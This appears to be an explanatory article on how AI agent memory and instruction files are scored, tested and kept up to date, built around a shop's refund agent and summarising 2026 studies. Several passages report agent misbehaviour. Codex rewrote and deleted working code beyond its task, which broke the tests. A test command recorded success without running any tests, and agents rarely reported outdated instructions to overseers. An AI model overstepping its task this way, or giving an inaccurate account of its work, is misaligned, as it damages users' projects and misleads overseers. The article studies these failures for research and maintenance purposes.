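An item can also get a low score because the tasks it applies to are hard. Simsek simulated a group of very useful memories that the system retrieved only for hard tasks. These tasks had a base success rate of 28%, compared with 78% for easy ones. The correlation between score and usefulness fell to −0.33, so an operator would have done better by ignoring the scores. Comparing hard tasks only with other hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14. The shop's item 4 could get a low score for this reason, since large refunds probably cause more trouble than small ones whatever guidance the agent has.

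### Learned scores have the same bias

Some memory systems learn a score, called a Q-value, instead of keeping counts. After each task, they update the score of every item they retrieved:

Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old)

Here r is the result, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and α sets how fast the score moves. If α is 0.1 and every item starts at 0.5, a success raises the score of every retrieved item to 0.55, including any that had no effect.

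Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, call the worst outcome the memory-reward trap: an item that contributes nothing, or does harm, gets a score higher than the agent's success rate without it. They show that the expected squared error, when someone reads the average result as the item's contribution, is:

(v₀ + a)² + σ²/n

In this formula, v₀ is the success rate without the item, and a is the distortion caused by its companions and by the kinds of task it appears in. The second term is the variance of the results divided by the number of times the system retrieved the item. Running more tasks shrinks only this term. If the shop's agent succeeds 80% of the time without an idle item, that item's score settles near 0.8 even with no distortion.

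Trying neglected items more often doesn't help much either. Yang and colleagues found that it gave more items some feedback but lowered the agent's performance, because more weak items could get credit for a success. Their system limits this problem by keeping only four entries per task. It averaged 0.753 on three agent benchmarks, 2.9 points above the best rival, but it still gives all retrieved entries the same reward. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026), which scores its memory cards by their average reward, acknowledges that a shared result can't show what each card contributed.

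### Why a longer log may not help

Behnam (2026) proves in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that, under a very common retrieval method, no log is long enough to show which guidance is worth keeping.

Suppose the chance of success is a baseline plus a value for each delivered item. A store has four items, A to D, and the system retrieves every possible pair once. That makes six tasks for five unknowns (four values and the baseline), which looks like plenty. But take any solution, raise all four values by some amount s and lower the baseline by 2s. The prediction for items i and j becomes:

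(b − 2s) + (vᵢ + s) + (vⱼ + s) = b + vᵢ + vⱼ

Nothing has changed, so the six results can't show which solution is right. The table gives three solutions that agree on all six pairs and shows two of those pairs as examples.

| | Baseline | A | B | C | D | A and B | C and D | A alone | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
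| With s = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| With s = −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Item C is useless in the first solution, helpful in the second and harmful in the third. Repeating the six pairs a million times would measure the success rates very precisely but would not show which of these effects C has.

Behnam then adds one task with a single item and one with three. The change no longer cancels out, because it moves the prediction for one item by −s and the prediction for three by +s, as the last two columns show. Once the success rates for the tasks in the log are known, only one set of four values fits them. Either extra task would be enough in this example. A single success or failure is a noisy measurement, so the operator would need many such tasks for a precise estimate.

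The general theorem is that a log in which the system retrieves exactly k items every time cannot determine any item's value, however many tasks it covers. An item's value is its Shapley value, averaged over queries. The theorem assumes that the expected result depends on the user's query and on which items the system retrieved, and that, averaged over queries, joint effects involve at most d items at once. It holds for any d. With d = 1, each item adds its own value, and with d = 2, pairs can also have joint effects, as duplicates do.

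The proof uses the same trick on a larger scale. If every item's own value rises by s, the baseline falls by ks, and any joint effects stay the same, then no prediction changes, because each contains exactly k items. A new task can't distinguish the original values from the shifted ones, since it contains k items too. Behnam also proves that if results are simply success or failure, and neither is ever certain, no estimation method can reliably converge on the true values. Standard regression software will still return a number for every item, without marking those numbers as arbitrary.

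This matters less if the operator only wants a ranking. In all three solutions A is worth 0.1 more than B, so the six pairs show which items to prefer when there are two places to fill. They don't show whether filling a place with C is better than leaving it empty, which an operator needs to know before pruning a store. If items can also have joint effects, a fixed k will generally leave the differences between items undetermined too, and the ranking is no longer reliable.

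The result also gives operators a reason to run some tasks without guidance. In the example, those runs would measure the baseline directly and so show which row of the table applies.

### Other gaps in a log

The theorem doesn't cover the shop's log because the host selects as many items as seem to apply. Items 2 and 3 also pose a problem because they apply to the same conversations. If they always appear together, the log can show at most their combined value. This is the extreme case of Simsek's problem, in which a useful memory is retrieved alongside one that contributes nothing. If the host includes an item in every prompt, as MemAlign does with its principles, that item's effect can't be separated from the baseline.

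Many benchmarks also give each question its own small set of memories. Behnam shows that asking a question once can determine the value of at most one of its memories. In HotpotQA, each question requires facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs and comes with about ten paragraphs, so the values of at least nine in ten would stay undetermined even if the number retrieved varied.

Behnam checked 14 memory benchmarks in 55 configurations, using the retrieval settings they specify. None of the configurations determined the value of any memory. Twelve of the benchmarks use separate stores for each question, document or conversation, and the other two use a shared store but retrieve a fixed number of items. The benchmarks are built to test answers, not to value memories, so this isn't a fault in their scores. But researchers can't use the benchmarks' ordinary logs to show that a method values memories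 correctly.

### LEDGER

Behnam's remedy, a method called LEDGER, has three parts:

1. Estimate only what the log determines. The software needs two counts for this check: how often the system retrieved each item, and how often it retrieved each pair together (if joint effects matter, it also needs counts for larger groups). It then estimates the determined values, with a confidence interval for each, and reports the rest as undetermined.
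2. Merge items that the system has always retrieved together, and value them as one. Behnam proves that this loses none of the values that the log already determined.
3. Change how the system retrieves. It draws the number of items at random from a few sizes, such as 3, 5 and 8. It fills about 40% of the places with whichever of the 20 most relevant items it has retrieved least often, and the remaining places with the closest matches.

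For example, if the prompt has five places for guidance, three go to the closest matches and two to relevant but seldom-used items. A question about refunds shouldn't bring up a rule about gift wrapping just because nobody has tested it lately.

The merging step compares only retrieval histories. It would combine items 2 and 3, as the shop wants, but it would also combine two unrelated rules that happened to have the same history. Near-duplicates that were retrieved in different tasks would stay separate.

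To test LEDGER, Behnam pooled the HotpotQA paragraphs into one store and retrieved from it 24 times for each of 300 questions. With ordinary top-k retrieval, Behnam could determine the value of only 0.1% of the 2,971 memories, even after varying the number retrieved. For any one question, the top eight paragraphs include the top five, which include the top three. The top three are therefore retrieved every time, so their value can't be separated from the baseline. LEDGER raised the share of memories whose value could be determined to 79.7%.

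This lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on 1,600 other questions. Purely random variation gave a worse tradeoff. One rule that made random choices 10% of the time lost 3.0 points and determined only 0.1% of the memories, while the random rules that determined 98% or more lost at least 13.3 points.

On two sets of questions about long conversations, LEDGER's retrieval didn't lower accuracy:

| Questions | Share of the needed evidence that top-k found | Change in accuracy with LEDGER, in points | 95% interval |
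|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 93% | −2.6 | −4.2 to −0.9 |
| LongMemEval | 46% | +0.8 | −1.9 to +3.8 |
| LoCoMo | 24% | +2.7 | +1.0 to +4.4 |

When top-k search already finds nearly everything, making room for a seldom-used item tends to push out something the agent needed. LEDGER lost 6.9 points on the HotpotQA questions for which top-k had found all the evidence, and gained 0.7 on the others. Recognising the first kind of question in advance would avoid most of the loss, but Behnam has no way to do that yet.

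The HotpotQA comparison also leaves out the drop in score from pooling the store. On LongMemEval, answering from a shared store instead of each question's own memories lowered the score by 15.7 points. A shop already has one shared store, so it wouldn't see this drop, but its customers also wouldn't ask the same 300 questions 24 times.

A more serious limitation is that a value the data can determine isn't necessarily the item's causal effect on success. LEDGER still retrieves by relevance, so which items appear in a task depends on what the user asked. If item 4 appears mostly in difficult conversations, LEDGER may estimate a low value for it, with a confidence interval, for the same reason Simsek's counters would. Adding information about the query to the model can remove part of this bias. Behnam acknowledges that the values describe an association between retrieval and success. LEDGER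 is therefore better at identifying values to discard than at guaranteeing that the remaining values are causal.

### Delivering items at random

Choosing items at random breaks the link between an item and the difficulty of the task. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) reserves some places in the prompt for randomly chosen memories and fills the rest by ordinary search. The random places are shared evenly among the memories, so with 90 tasks, two random places per task and a pool of 32 memories, each memory gets five or six trials. A memory's estimated value is the average result in those trials minus the average result in the other tasks.

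The method is for memories that the search never finds. If the search never retrieves an item, deleting it changes nothing, so a system that scores items by their effect will rate it as worthless. In tests, this happened to 54% of the memories that a question needed on LongMemEval and 67% on LoCoMo.

Random delivery helped only moderately. The estimates ranked a needed memory above an unneeded one 66% of the time, compared with 54% when the researchers instead removed memories from the store at random. Estimating a memory's value separately for each question raised this to 78% on LoCoMo. But those values poorly predicted what a memory would contribute to new questions, and no way of averaging them gave a correlation above 0.10. Behnam and Wang therefore don't recommend using the estimates to decide what to keep.

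The memories in that study were facts from conversations, most of which matter to about one question in thirty. A rule such as item 1 applies to every refund, so its average value probably better predicts its value in the next case. Choosing the pool is a harder problem for any store. The researchers made sure their pool included the memories their questions needed. They also tried three methods that an operator could actually use to choose a pool, and these found almost none of the needed memories.

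Behnam and Wang also work out how cautious a system should be about deleting memories. It should delete one only when the evidence of harm is strong, because it can remove a mistakenly kept memory later but can't find out whether a deleted one would have been useful. In their tests, this caution reduced the number of needed memories deleted from 27 to 6. Mistakes matter less if the system archives memories instead of deleting them.

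Their design is compatible with Behnam's theorem even though it keeps the number of places fixed, because the two papers measure different things. Random delivery shows whether an item is better than whatever would otherwise have had its place, and the theorem allows such comparisons.

### Rerunning tasks to assign credit

Other systems get the missing comparisons by running the task again with different items.

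*MemLens* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the Shapley values of stored memories using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B by default, in place of the agent. The small model answers a question with a sample of subsets of the memories, another model scores the answers, and the system keeps memories whose value exceeds a threshold. Wei and colleagues report a better trade-off between answer quality, speed and token use on their own set of artificial study sessions, but their demonstration paper gives little detail for judging this result. A small model may also benefit from reminders that the shop's model doesn't need, or fail to follow a complicated rule that the larger model handles well.

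*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses deletion to train a model that manages an agent's memory. The agent answers test questions and cites the memory entries it used. The software then deletes a cited entry, repeats the search and has the agent answer again. For a correct answer, an entry gets 0.3 points if the search retrieved it, 0.6 if the agent cited it and 1 if deleting it made the answer wrong. If deleting a cited entry corrects a wrong answer, the entry loses a point.

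On LoCoMo, a manager trained only on overall results reached 63.4% accuracy. Adding credit for retrieval and citation raised this to 70.2%, and adding credit from the deletion tests raised it to 77.5%. Only the deletion credit changed in that last step, so the gain is good evidence that interventions provide information missing from logs. The tests roughly doubled the computation needed for the quizzes.

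One deletion per question was enough only because Jia and colleagues wrote questions that each depended on a single piece of the conversation. Removing that piece made the answer wrong 98.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the benchmark's questions. They estimate that each test using the benchmark's questions would need about 340 repetitions. Even with the specially written questions, 32% of deletions from the store made no difference, mostly because the store held the same information elsewhere.

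Jia and colleagues also give zero credit to entries that the system never read, which were 74.6% of the total. Deleting them all changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. This result is compatible with Behnam and Wang's warning against treating such entries as worthless, because an unread entry contributed nothing to the logged runs but might have helped if the search had found it. An operator should therefore fix the search before deleting unread entries.

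*Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of uncertainty. Its system, BEAM, represents a memory's usefulness for the current task as a beta distribution, which has one parameter for favourable evidence and one for unfavourable. Starting from no evidence, a memory with one success in one trial would have an average of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.24, while one with 97 successes in 100 would have 0.96 and 0.02. A plain success rate would rank the first memory higher, at 100%. BEAM uses a small trained model, rather than simple counts, to predict both parameters from the task and the memory's text, so a memory can have a high value for one kind of task and a low one for another.

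BEAM chooses memories by drawing a random number from each one's distribution and taking those with the highest numbers. Memories of uncertain value sometimes get high numbers, so they get tried. BEAM then reruns the task without each chosen memory in turn and uses the results to train the predictor. Suppose one useful and one idle memory are in the prompt when the agent succeeds, and the agent fails without the useful one. BEAM's formula gives the useful memory a target of 1 and the idle one 0.5. Counters would have credited both equally.

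Across five sets of reasoning and programming problems, BEAM averaged 3.9 points higher than the best rival with one model and 2.4 points higher with another. With the first model, two of the five rival memory systems did slightly worse on average than no memory. BEAM's reruns always start from the full set of chosen memories, so duplicates can still hide each other's effects. *MemCredit* (2026) addresses this by also testing a memory alone and alongside part of the set. It treats the resulting credit as specific to that situation, not as a fixed property of the memory.

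In all of these tests, software could grade the answers immediately, but a shop may not know for weeks whether a refund conversation went well.

### The price of experimenting

The shop can safely test some of its items on customers. For example, it could leave out item 6, about short replies, in a random half of the conversations where it applies. At worst, some customers in a hurry would get long-winded replies. With 800 conversations in each half and a success rate of around 80%, the difference between the two halves' success rates would have a standard error of 2 percentage points.

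Item 4 is a safety rule. If the host withholds it at random, the agent may pay out refunds that a person should have checked. Without items 2 and 3, the agent may promise a date that the shop can't keep. Behnam and Wang warn that randomising memories can make individual responses worse, and tell operators to weigh that against what they learn. For a safety rule, what they learn often won't justify the risk. Safety rules also shouldn't have to compete for places in the prompt, because LEDGER's seldom-used items could push one out.

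But if the host always delivers a rule when it applies, the log contains no comparable cases without it. The measure of success can also be misleading. Item 4 is meant to pass customers to staff, so if the shop counts the conversations its agent resolves, as Fin does, every successful handoff counts as a failure. Item 2 disappoints customers now but is meant to prevent complaints later. A system that pruned the store by resolution rate might well remove these two items first.

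The shop can test such rules offline by running saved or simulated conversations with and without the rule while the refund tool is disconnected from real money. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) similarly estimates the value of rules before deployment. It runs a model on training problems with random subsets of the stored rules, converts the results into Shapley values and uses them to adjust which rules the system retrieves later.

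Like the removal test, an offline test of a safety rule needs difficult conversations, such as ones in which a customer keeps asking for a refund date. If the agent without the rule would promise a date in one ordinary conversation in a thousand, a test on a thousand ordinary conversations has a 37% chance of including no such promise. The shop then has to adjust the results for how rare difficult conversations are. If the rule prevents a promise in 40% of them, and they make up 1% of real conversations, it prevents about four promises per thousand real conversations. The shop can compare that with what a broken promise costs.

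## What happens when guidance goes out of date, and why is it so rarely removed?

An item's value can change after the shop has measured it. Item 4 still gives the old 200-euro limit, so it sends some customers to staff unnecessarily. Nobody can tell from the item's wording that the limit is out of date, so someone has to notice and correct it, and often nobody does. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied 3,387 instruction files for coding agents from 1,000 software projects in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*. Of the files whose history they analysed, 40.4% had only one recorded change.

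Guidance goes out of date in busy projects too. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives an example from Supabase, whose developers moved a dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages. For 13 days afterwards, a file for agents still gave the version as 18 and advised against the newer features.

### Instructions that contradict working code

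To measure what agents do with such files, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects. In each, the existing code followed one set of conventions and the instruction file specified another. For example, the code might report progress through Python's logging module while the file required plain print statements. An agent had to add a feature that involved four or five of these choices. For each of the 16 kinds of convention, the code's option and the file's option were swapped in some projects, so a model's own preferences couldn't explain the results.

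Claude Code (on Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (on GPT-6 Sol) each attempted every project four times, for a total of 320 runs. Two of the attempts used the project's file alone. The other two also used a sentence in the user's own instruction file, instructing the agent to follow the existing code wherever code and documentation disagreed and to point out each inconsistency.

| | Claude Code, file alone | Claude Code, with the sentence | Codex, file alone | Codex, with the sentence |
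|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

With the outdated file alone, 90.1% of all choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. Adding the sentence raised the share matching the code to 91.4%.

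Claude Code nearly always noticed the conflict between the instruction file and the code, but mostly followed the file. In one reply it listed four modules that still used the older conventions and said they violated the instruction file, so it took the code to be at fault. Codex sometimes acted on the same assumption. In the 20 runs where it rewrote existing code, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

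### Does the file's rank explain this?

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to the instruction hierarchy, which ranks user messages above tool output. The host delivers the instruction file in a user message, but the agent receives the code as the output of a file-reading tool. As expected if that is the cause, agents followed the file even after noticing the conflict, and an instruction that ranked the code higher reversed the result. Claude Code also introduces the file with an emphatic order to obey it, but Codex doesn't and followed the file even more often, so the behaviour doesn't require that wording.

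The agents would also produce these results if they took the file as a statement of what the team wants. A project halfway through a planned change looks like one with an outdated file, since in both cases the code uses one convention and the file specifies another. An agent that assumed a planned change would report the conflict and follow the file, but switch to the code as soon as it was instructed to. Xu and Wu kept the file in the same place throughout, so to separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change how the agent receives the file, for instance by having it open the file with the same tool it uses for the code.

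Rank can't be the whole explanation either, and the content of a rule probably matters too. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration, although those lines had the same rank as the rest.

The sentence worked so well partly because the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. It would do harm where the file is right and the code is wrong. Suppose a team bans an insecure way of querying its database and updates the instruction file first. An agent given the sentence would copy the insecure method from the old code. It would probably mention the inconsistency, but that helps only if someone reads the report.

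The shop could write a similar sentence telling its agent to follow the refund system's current settings over any stored item. This would solve the problem with item 4, but if a faulty update set the refund limit to 5,000 euros, the agent would follow that too.

### Outdated commands and locations

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*. They took three real lines from the instruction files of active projects, each correct until developers moved some code. The lines gave a command for running tests, the location of a piece of code, and the steps for adding a component. The researchers planted bugs in the projects and had Claude Code fix them with the line left outdated, corrected or deleted. They did 732 runs in total, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

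| Line | Outdated | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version they had. The researchers could detect extra effort for a whole case only with Sonnet on the test command, where it made 7.8 tool calls per run instead of 5.8. That difference is tentative because it is not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

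The outdated command ran no tests because the old test folder no longer existed, yet the host recorded a success. This happened because the agents had passed the command's output through a program that shortens text, and that program finished normally. This is a more worrying problem than the small numbers above. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the repair tested nothing, though Sonnet went on to run real tests in all 40.

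No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. In the 133 runs where agents used an old path, they mentioned the problem in 21 of the final reports and never suggested correcting the line. The agents' task was to fix a bug, so this shows only what they do unprompted. In only 2 of the 133 runs, the agent cited the instruction file before first using the old path. An overseer who read only the transcript would therefore have had trouble tracing the wasted calls to the file, but comparing runs with and without the line made the cause clear.

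The two studies differ mainly in what happens when an agent follows the outdated line. An agent sent to a missing folder gets an error or an empty result, so it searches for the right one, but a print statement still works in a project that uses logging, so nothing corrects the agent. Xu and Wu's features also required a choice about every convention, while none of the bugs in the code-location case required the file that the outdated line named. The choice of measure matters too, because Claude Code would have seemed unaffected if Xu and Wu had counted only passing tests.

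Item 4 is more like the lines in Xu and Wu's projects. Handing over a 240-euro refund causes no error, so the agent could do it for years. An item with an outdated link to a returns form would cause less trouble, because the agent or the customer would soon find that it was broken.

Deleting an outdated line is easier than correcting it but doesn't work as well. Without the steps for adding a component, agents in a quarter of runs guessed the old folder from the code's structure. Without the test command, Sonnet used as many tool calls as it did with the outdated one. Mehtiyev and colleagues also describe an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, in which agents chose the preferred way of writing code every time with a correct written standard, 33% of the time with no standard, and never with a standard that recommended a worse way. If the shop deleted item 4, the agent's guidance would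 contain no limit.

### Changes that nobody announces

In these studies, the agent could read the code to find out what was currently true. In a conversation, it may have to infer that something has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys cycling to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The later message doesn't contradict the earlier one, but an assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes for a while.

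Their benchmark has 400 cases like this, with the two statements placed in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half the cases, both statements concern the same thing, such as the city where the user lives. In the other half, a change in one thing affects another, as with the broken leg. Each case comes with three requests:

- A direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
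- A request with a false premise, such as asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- An ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for the week.

The table gives the share of correct responses for some of the systems, averaged over both kinds of case.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% |
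| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem, a memory system | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM, the researchers' own system | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% |

A model can recognise that a memory is outdated and still fail to act on the update. Qwen3.5-27B answered 59% of direct questions correctly but handled only 31% of ordinary requests correctly. False premises were harder still, which matters for the shop because customers often state a premise ("since you refund postage, ...").

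These models date from the first months of 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Some of the cases also depend on debatable inferences. In one, a user who lives in Portland mentions finding a desert scorpion in a boot. The benchmark treats this as a sign that the user has moved, though an assistant might reasonably wait for more evidence.

Chao and colleagues investigated why LightMem failed. For the direct questions, its search found the newer statement 77.5% of the time, yet 56% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. The problem began when the system saved the newer statement. The outdated statement was among the three most similar entries 60.5% of the time, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of these as needing an update, so it kept both statements without resolving the conflict at that point.

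CUPMEM settles the conflict when it saves new information. It looks for existing entries that the new information could affect, including entries on related subjects, and a model decides whether each one still holds, is outdated, needs replacing or has become uncertain. This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, although the same researchers designed both the system and the benchmark. CUPMEM scored only 37.5% on ordinary requests, so correcting the stored entries doesn't ensure that the model uses the corrections.

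Rules can become outdated in the same indirect way. If the shop's courier stops delivering on Saturdays, a rule to offer customers Saturday redelivery is wrong, even if the courier never mentions redeliveries. Whoever records the change needs to search for guidance that depends on it.

### An old item beside its replacement

Leaving an old item in the store after adding a corrected one can also cause errors. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer. When the prompt contained the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered every question correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated fact with an outdated version of the current one, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 errors repeated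 the outdated fact.

The old facts had an unfair advantage, though, because many were true in the real world and the updates were invented. One update named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which Pierre Beaumarchais wrote. The models may have relied on what they had learned in training, which wouldn't happen with a shop's refund limit.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested four small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) on details that a model can't know in advance, such as the room for a meeting. The prompt contained the current room from a calendar and the old room from a stored note. The 8-billion-parameter model never followed a plain outdated note. In tests that also varied the note's label, source and position, dating the note later than the calendar entry made this model follow it 56 percentage points more often on average, and the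 smallest model 26 points more often. Dating the note one day later was enough to cause an increase.

The model was right to trust the later date, but the date itself was misleading. The same error could easily occur in a real store if the software dates each item by when someone last saved it. Correcting a spelling mistake in the old version of item 4 would then make that version look newer than the announcement of the 500-euro limit. The date should show when the rule took effect.

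Hu and Ramachandran also compared ways of handling outdated information. With the old and current information side by side and unmarked, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 41% of the time. Adding a source and date to each raised this to 95%, and removing the old information raised it to 100%. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 43%, 72% and 100%. In a related test, an instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source made little difference. Larger models may manage with dates alone, but it is safer for the host to leave the old version out of the prompt.

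### Retiring an item when results turn against it

If nobody announces a change, a system can still infer it from failures. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, describe a store in which each entry has a key for its subject, a value, and counts of the results that support it (s) and contradict it (f). The system estimates whether the entry is still valid as:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

It retires an entry when q falls below 0.3 after at least five results, or when the recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three. The second test is there to catch sudden changes, because an entry with three early successes would need nine failures before q fell below 0.3 (to 4/14, or 0.29). Retired entries go into an archive, where people can inspect them and the system can restore them. Restoring would suit guidance about a longer returns period that a shop offers every December.

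Zhou and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks in which the agent had to choose a tool. At one point, the tool that had worked stopped working and a different one became correct. During that phase, the success rates were:

| Type of memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Keep every entry (append-only) | 0.210 |
| Let a newer success replace an older one | 0.210 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| Clear the memory after failures | 0.796 |
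| TEPA | 0.950 |

An agent that kept every entry therefore did worse than one with no memory. Replacing old entries with new successes didn't help because the agent kept choosing the old tool and so had no new success to save.

The researchers also derive a condition for when this happens. Let ξ be the chance that an outdated item reaches the prompt, η the chance that the agent then follows it, and b the gain in success from items that are still correct. A store does more harm than having no memory if:

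ξη > b

If the host delivers an outdated item in half of all tasks and the agent follows it 90% of the time, the agent follows outdated guidance in 45% of tasks. The correct items would have to raise the success rate by at least 45 points to offset the resulting failures.

The simulated agents were fixed programs, not language models, so the 0.210 shows what happens when an agent relies completely on its memory. Zhou and colleagues separately tested a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 300 questions about facts that had changed, with each change stated outright in the history. Accuracy was 58.3% from keeping everything and 89.0% from either TEPA or simple replacement. When staff know about a change, as with the refund limit, replacing the old item is enough.

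TEPA also has limits. On a much longer history, it answered none of the questions correctly, whereas a system that kept everything answered 35% correctly. It can detect a conflict only if both entries have the same key. When it was given wrong keys 20% of the time, its success rate in the tool simulation fell from 0.950 to 0.777. To use the method on item 4, the shop would also need to record a needless handover as a failure, which it could do by counting the refunds that staff approve without changing anything.

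### Why old instructions accumulate

Operators seem to add guidance faster than they remove it. Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 instructions through the edit histories of coding agents' instruction files. On average, the number of instructions in a file grew by 226%. Excluding large rewrites, each saved edit added a net 4.7 instructions.

Rewrites that deleted at least three quarters of a file's instructions at once accounted for about 67% of all instructions removed. In the 52 files with enough history to compare before and after, such a rewrite cut the median file by 73%. The files then grew by 4.8% per edit, compared with 2.8% before the rewrite. Some of this growth came from old instructions being added back. Of the new instructions that repeated something the file had once contained, 60% restored an instruction that a rewrite had removed.

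Chakrabarti also estimated how the chance of an individual deletion changes with age:

h(a) = s·e^(−ba)

Here a is the instruction's age, counted in edits to the file, s is the initial chance of deletion (fitted at 0.072), and b is the rate at which that chance declines (fitted at 0.222). A new instruction has about a 7% chance of being deleted at an edit. That chance halves roughly every three edits and is below 1% after ten. If the pattern continued indefinitely, about three quarters of instructions would never be deleted individually.

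If maintainers removed instructions as they became outdated, we would expect the opposite, since older instructions have had more time to become wrong. Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why an instruction is there, and calls the result "catastrophic remembering". Maintainers can still see the instruction but don't know what might go wrong without it, so they leave it in.

If a maintainer doesn't know why someone added an instruction, they would have to test every combination of instructions to be certain that it is unnecessary. The median file has 39 instructions, which gives about 550 billion combinations. Removing one instruction at a time isn't enough, because duplicates such as items 2 and 3 hide each other's effects. If the maintainer knows the reason, they may only need to check whether it still applies.

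The argument describes the worst case. Most instructions don't interact, and a maintainer who tested every pair among 39 instructions would have only 741 pairs to test. But each pair needs repeated runs on suitable tasks, so even this would be too much work for most teams.

The deletion rates fit the theory but don't prove it. The instructions that survive may be the good ones, although Chakrabarti tested a version of this idea and it fitted the data much worse. People may also undo recent edits because those are the ones they are looking at. An instruction's own author was 1.33 times as likely as other people to delete it, which would be expected under either explanation.

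### Recording why an item exists

Chakrabarti tested the theory more directly by giving some maintainers a record of the reasons. Each maintainer was a model that had to discover the hidden requirements of a writing task, such as a set number of paragraphs, by adding instructions to a prompt or deleting them. After each attempt, it received only vague complaints, such as that the response had the wrong number of sentences. A fresh copy of the model took over each round and knew only what the prompt contained about earlier rounds. In one version of the experiment, maintainers could attach comments that later maintainers read but the model doing the writing did not.

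After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, prompts without comments were 211.3% larger than they needed to be, compared with 1.4% for prompts with comments. Both sets met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so the extra instructions did not improve the results. But the original instructions for these tasks met 85.6%, so neither group of maintainers had learned to write good prompts. The tasks were also small, with two or three necessary instructions each, and Chakrabarti ran this version only once.

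The content of the comments made a large difference. The successful ones followed a fixed form that recorded four things: the failure that led to the instruction, the maintainer's theory about its cause, what would disprove that theory, and which ideas had already failed. In a shorter version of the test, maintainers who wrote explanations in their own words ended with prompts 83.6% too large, almost the same as the 84.1% without comments. A team that asks people to "add a reason" may therefore gain little unless it specifies what to record.

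The reasons for an instruction can sometimes be recovered later. Chakrabarti had a model read the edit histories of 11 real projects and reconstruct why each instruction existed. Another model then used these notes to shorten the files. Chakrabarti tested how well a coding agent followed the instructions that the projects' maintainers had chosen to keep.

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
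|---|---|---|
| Before any rewrite | 111 | 42.1% |
| The project's own rewrite | 27 | 37.5% |
| Shortened by a model without reasons | 105 | 37.6% |
| Shortened by a model with reconstructed reasons | 92 | 44.2% |

These differences come from only 11 files, so they are a rough guide, but they suggest that a good edit history preserves some of the reasons people have forgotten.

### Looking after a store

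The evidence supports keeping more than the text of each item. After raising its limit, the shop might store item 4 like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | Refunds above 500 euros go to a human. |
| Version | 2, in force from 3 March; replaces version 1, which had a limit of 200 euros |
| Reason | The agent paid three large refunds for goods that customers never returned. |
| No longer needed if | The refund system checks returns before it pays |
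| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Next review | 1 September |

The agent should receive only the text of the guidance, without the comments. When Chakrabarti showed the comments to the model that wrote the responses as well, the prompts were 28.5% larger than necessary and the responses met no more of the requirements. This agrees with the earlier finding that agents don't follow a rule any better when they are given a reason for it.

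The host uses the version and its starting date to determine which rule to deliver and which to keep only in the archive. If a rule has no owner, a reported conflict may go unaddressed. Agents can report conflicts, since both of Xu and Wu's agents pointed out the inconsistencies in every run where the user's file included an instruction to do so. Shanto and colleagues found that instruction files seldom include sections on who owns them or when to update them.

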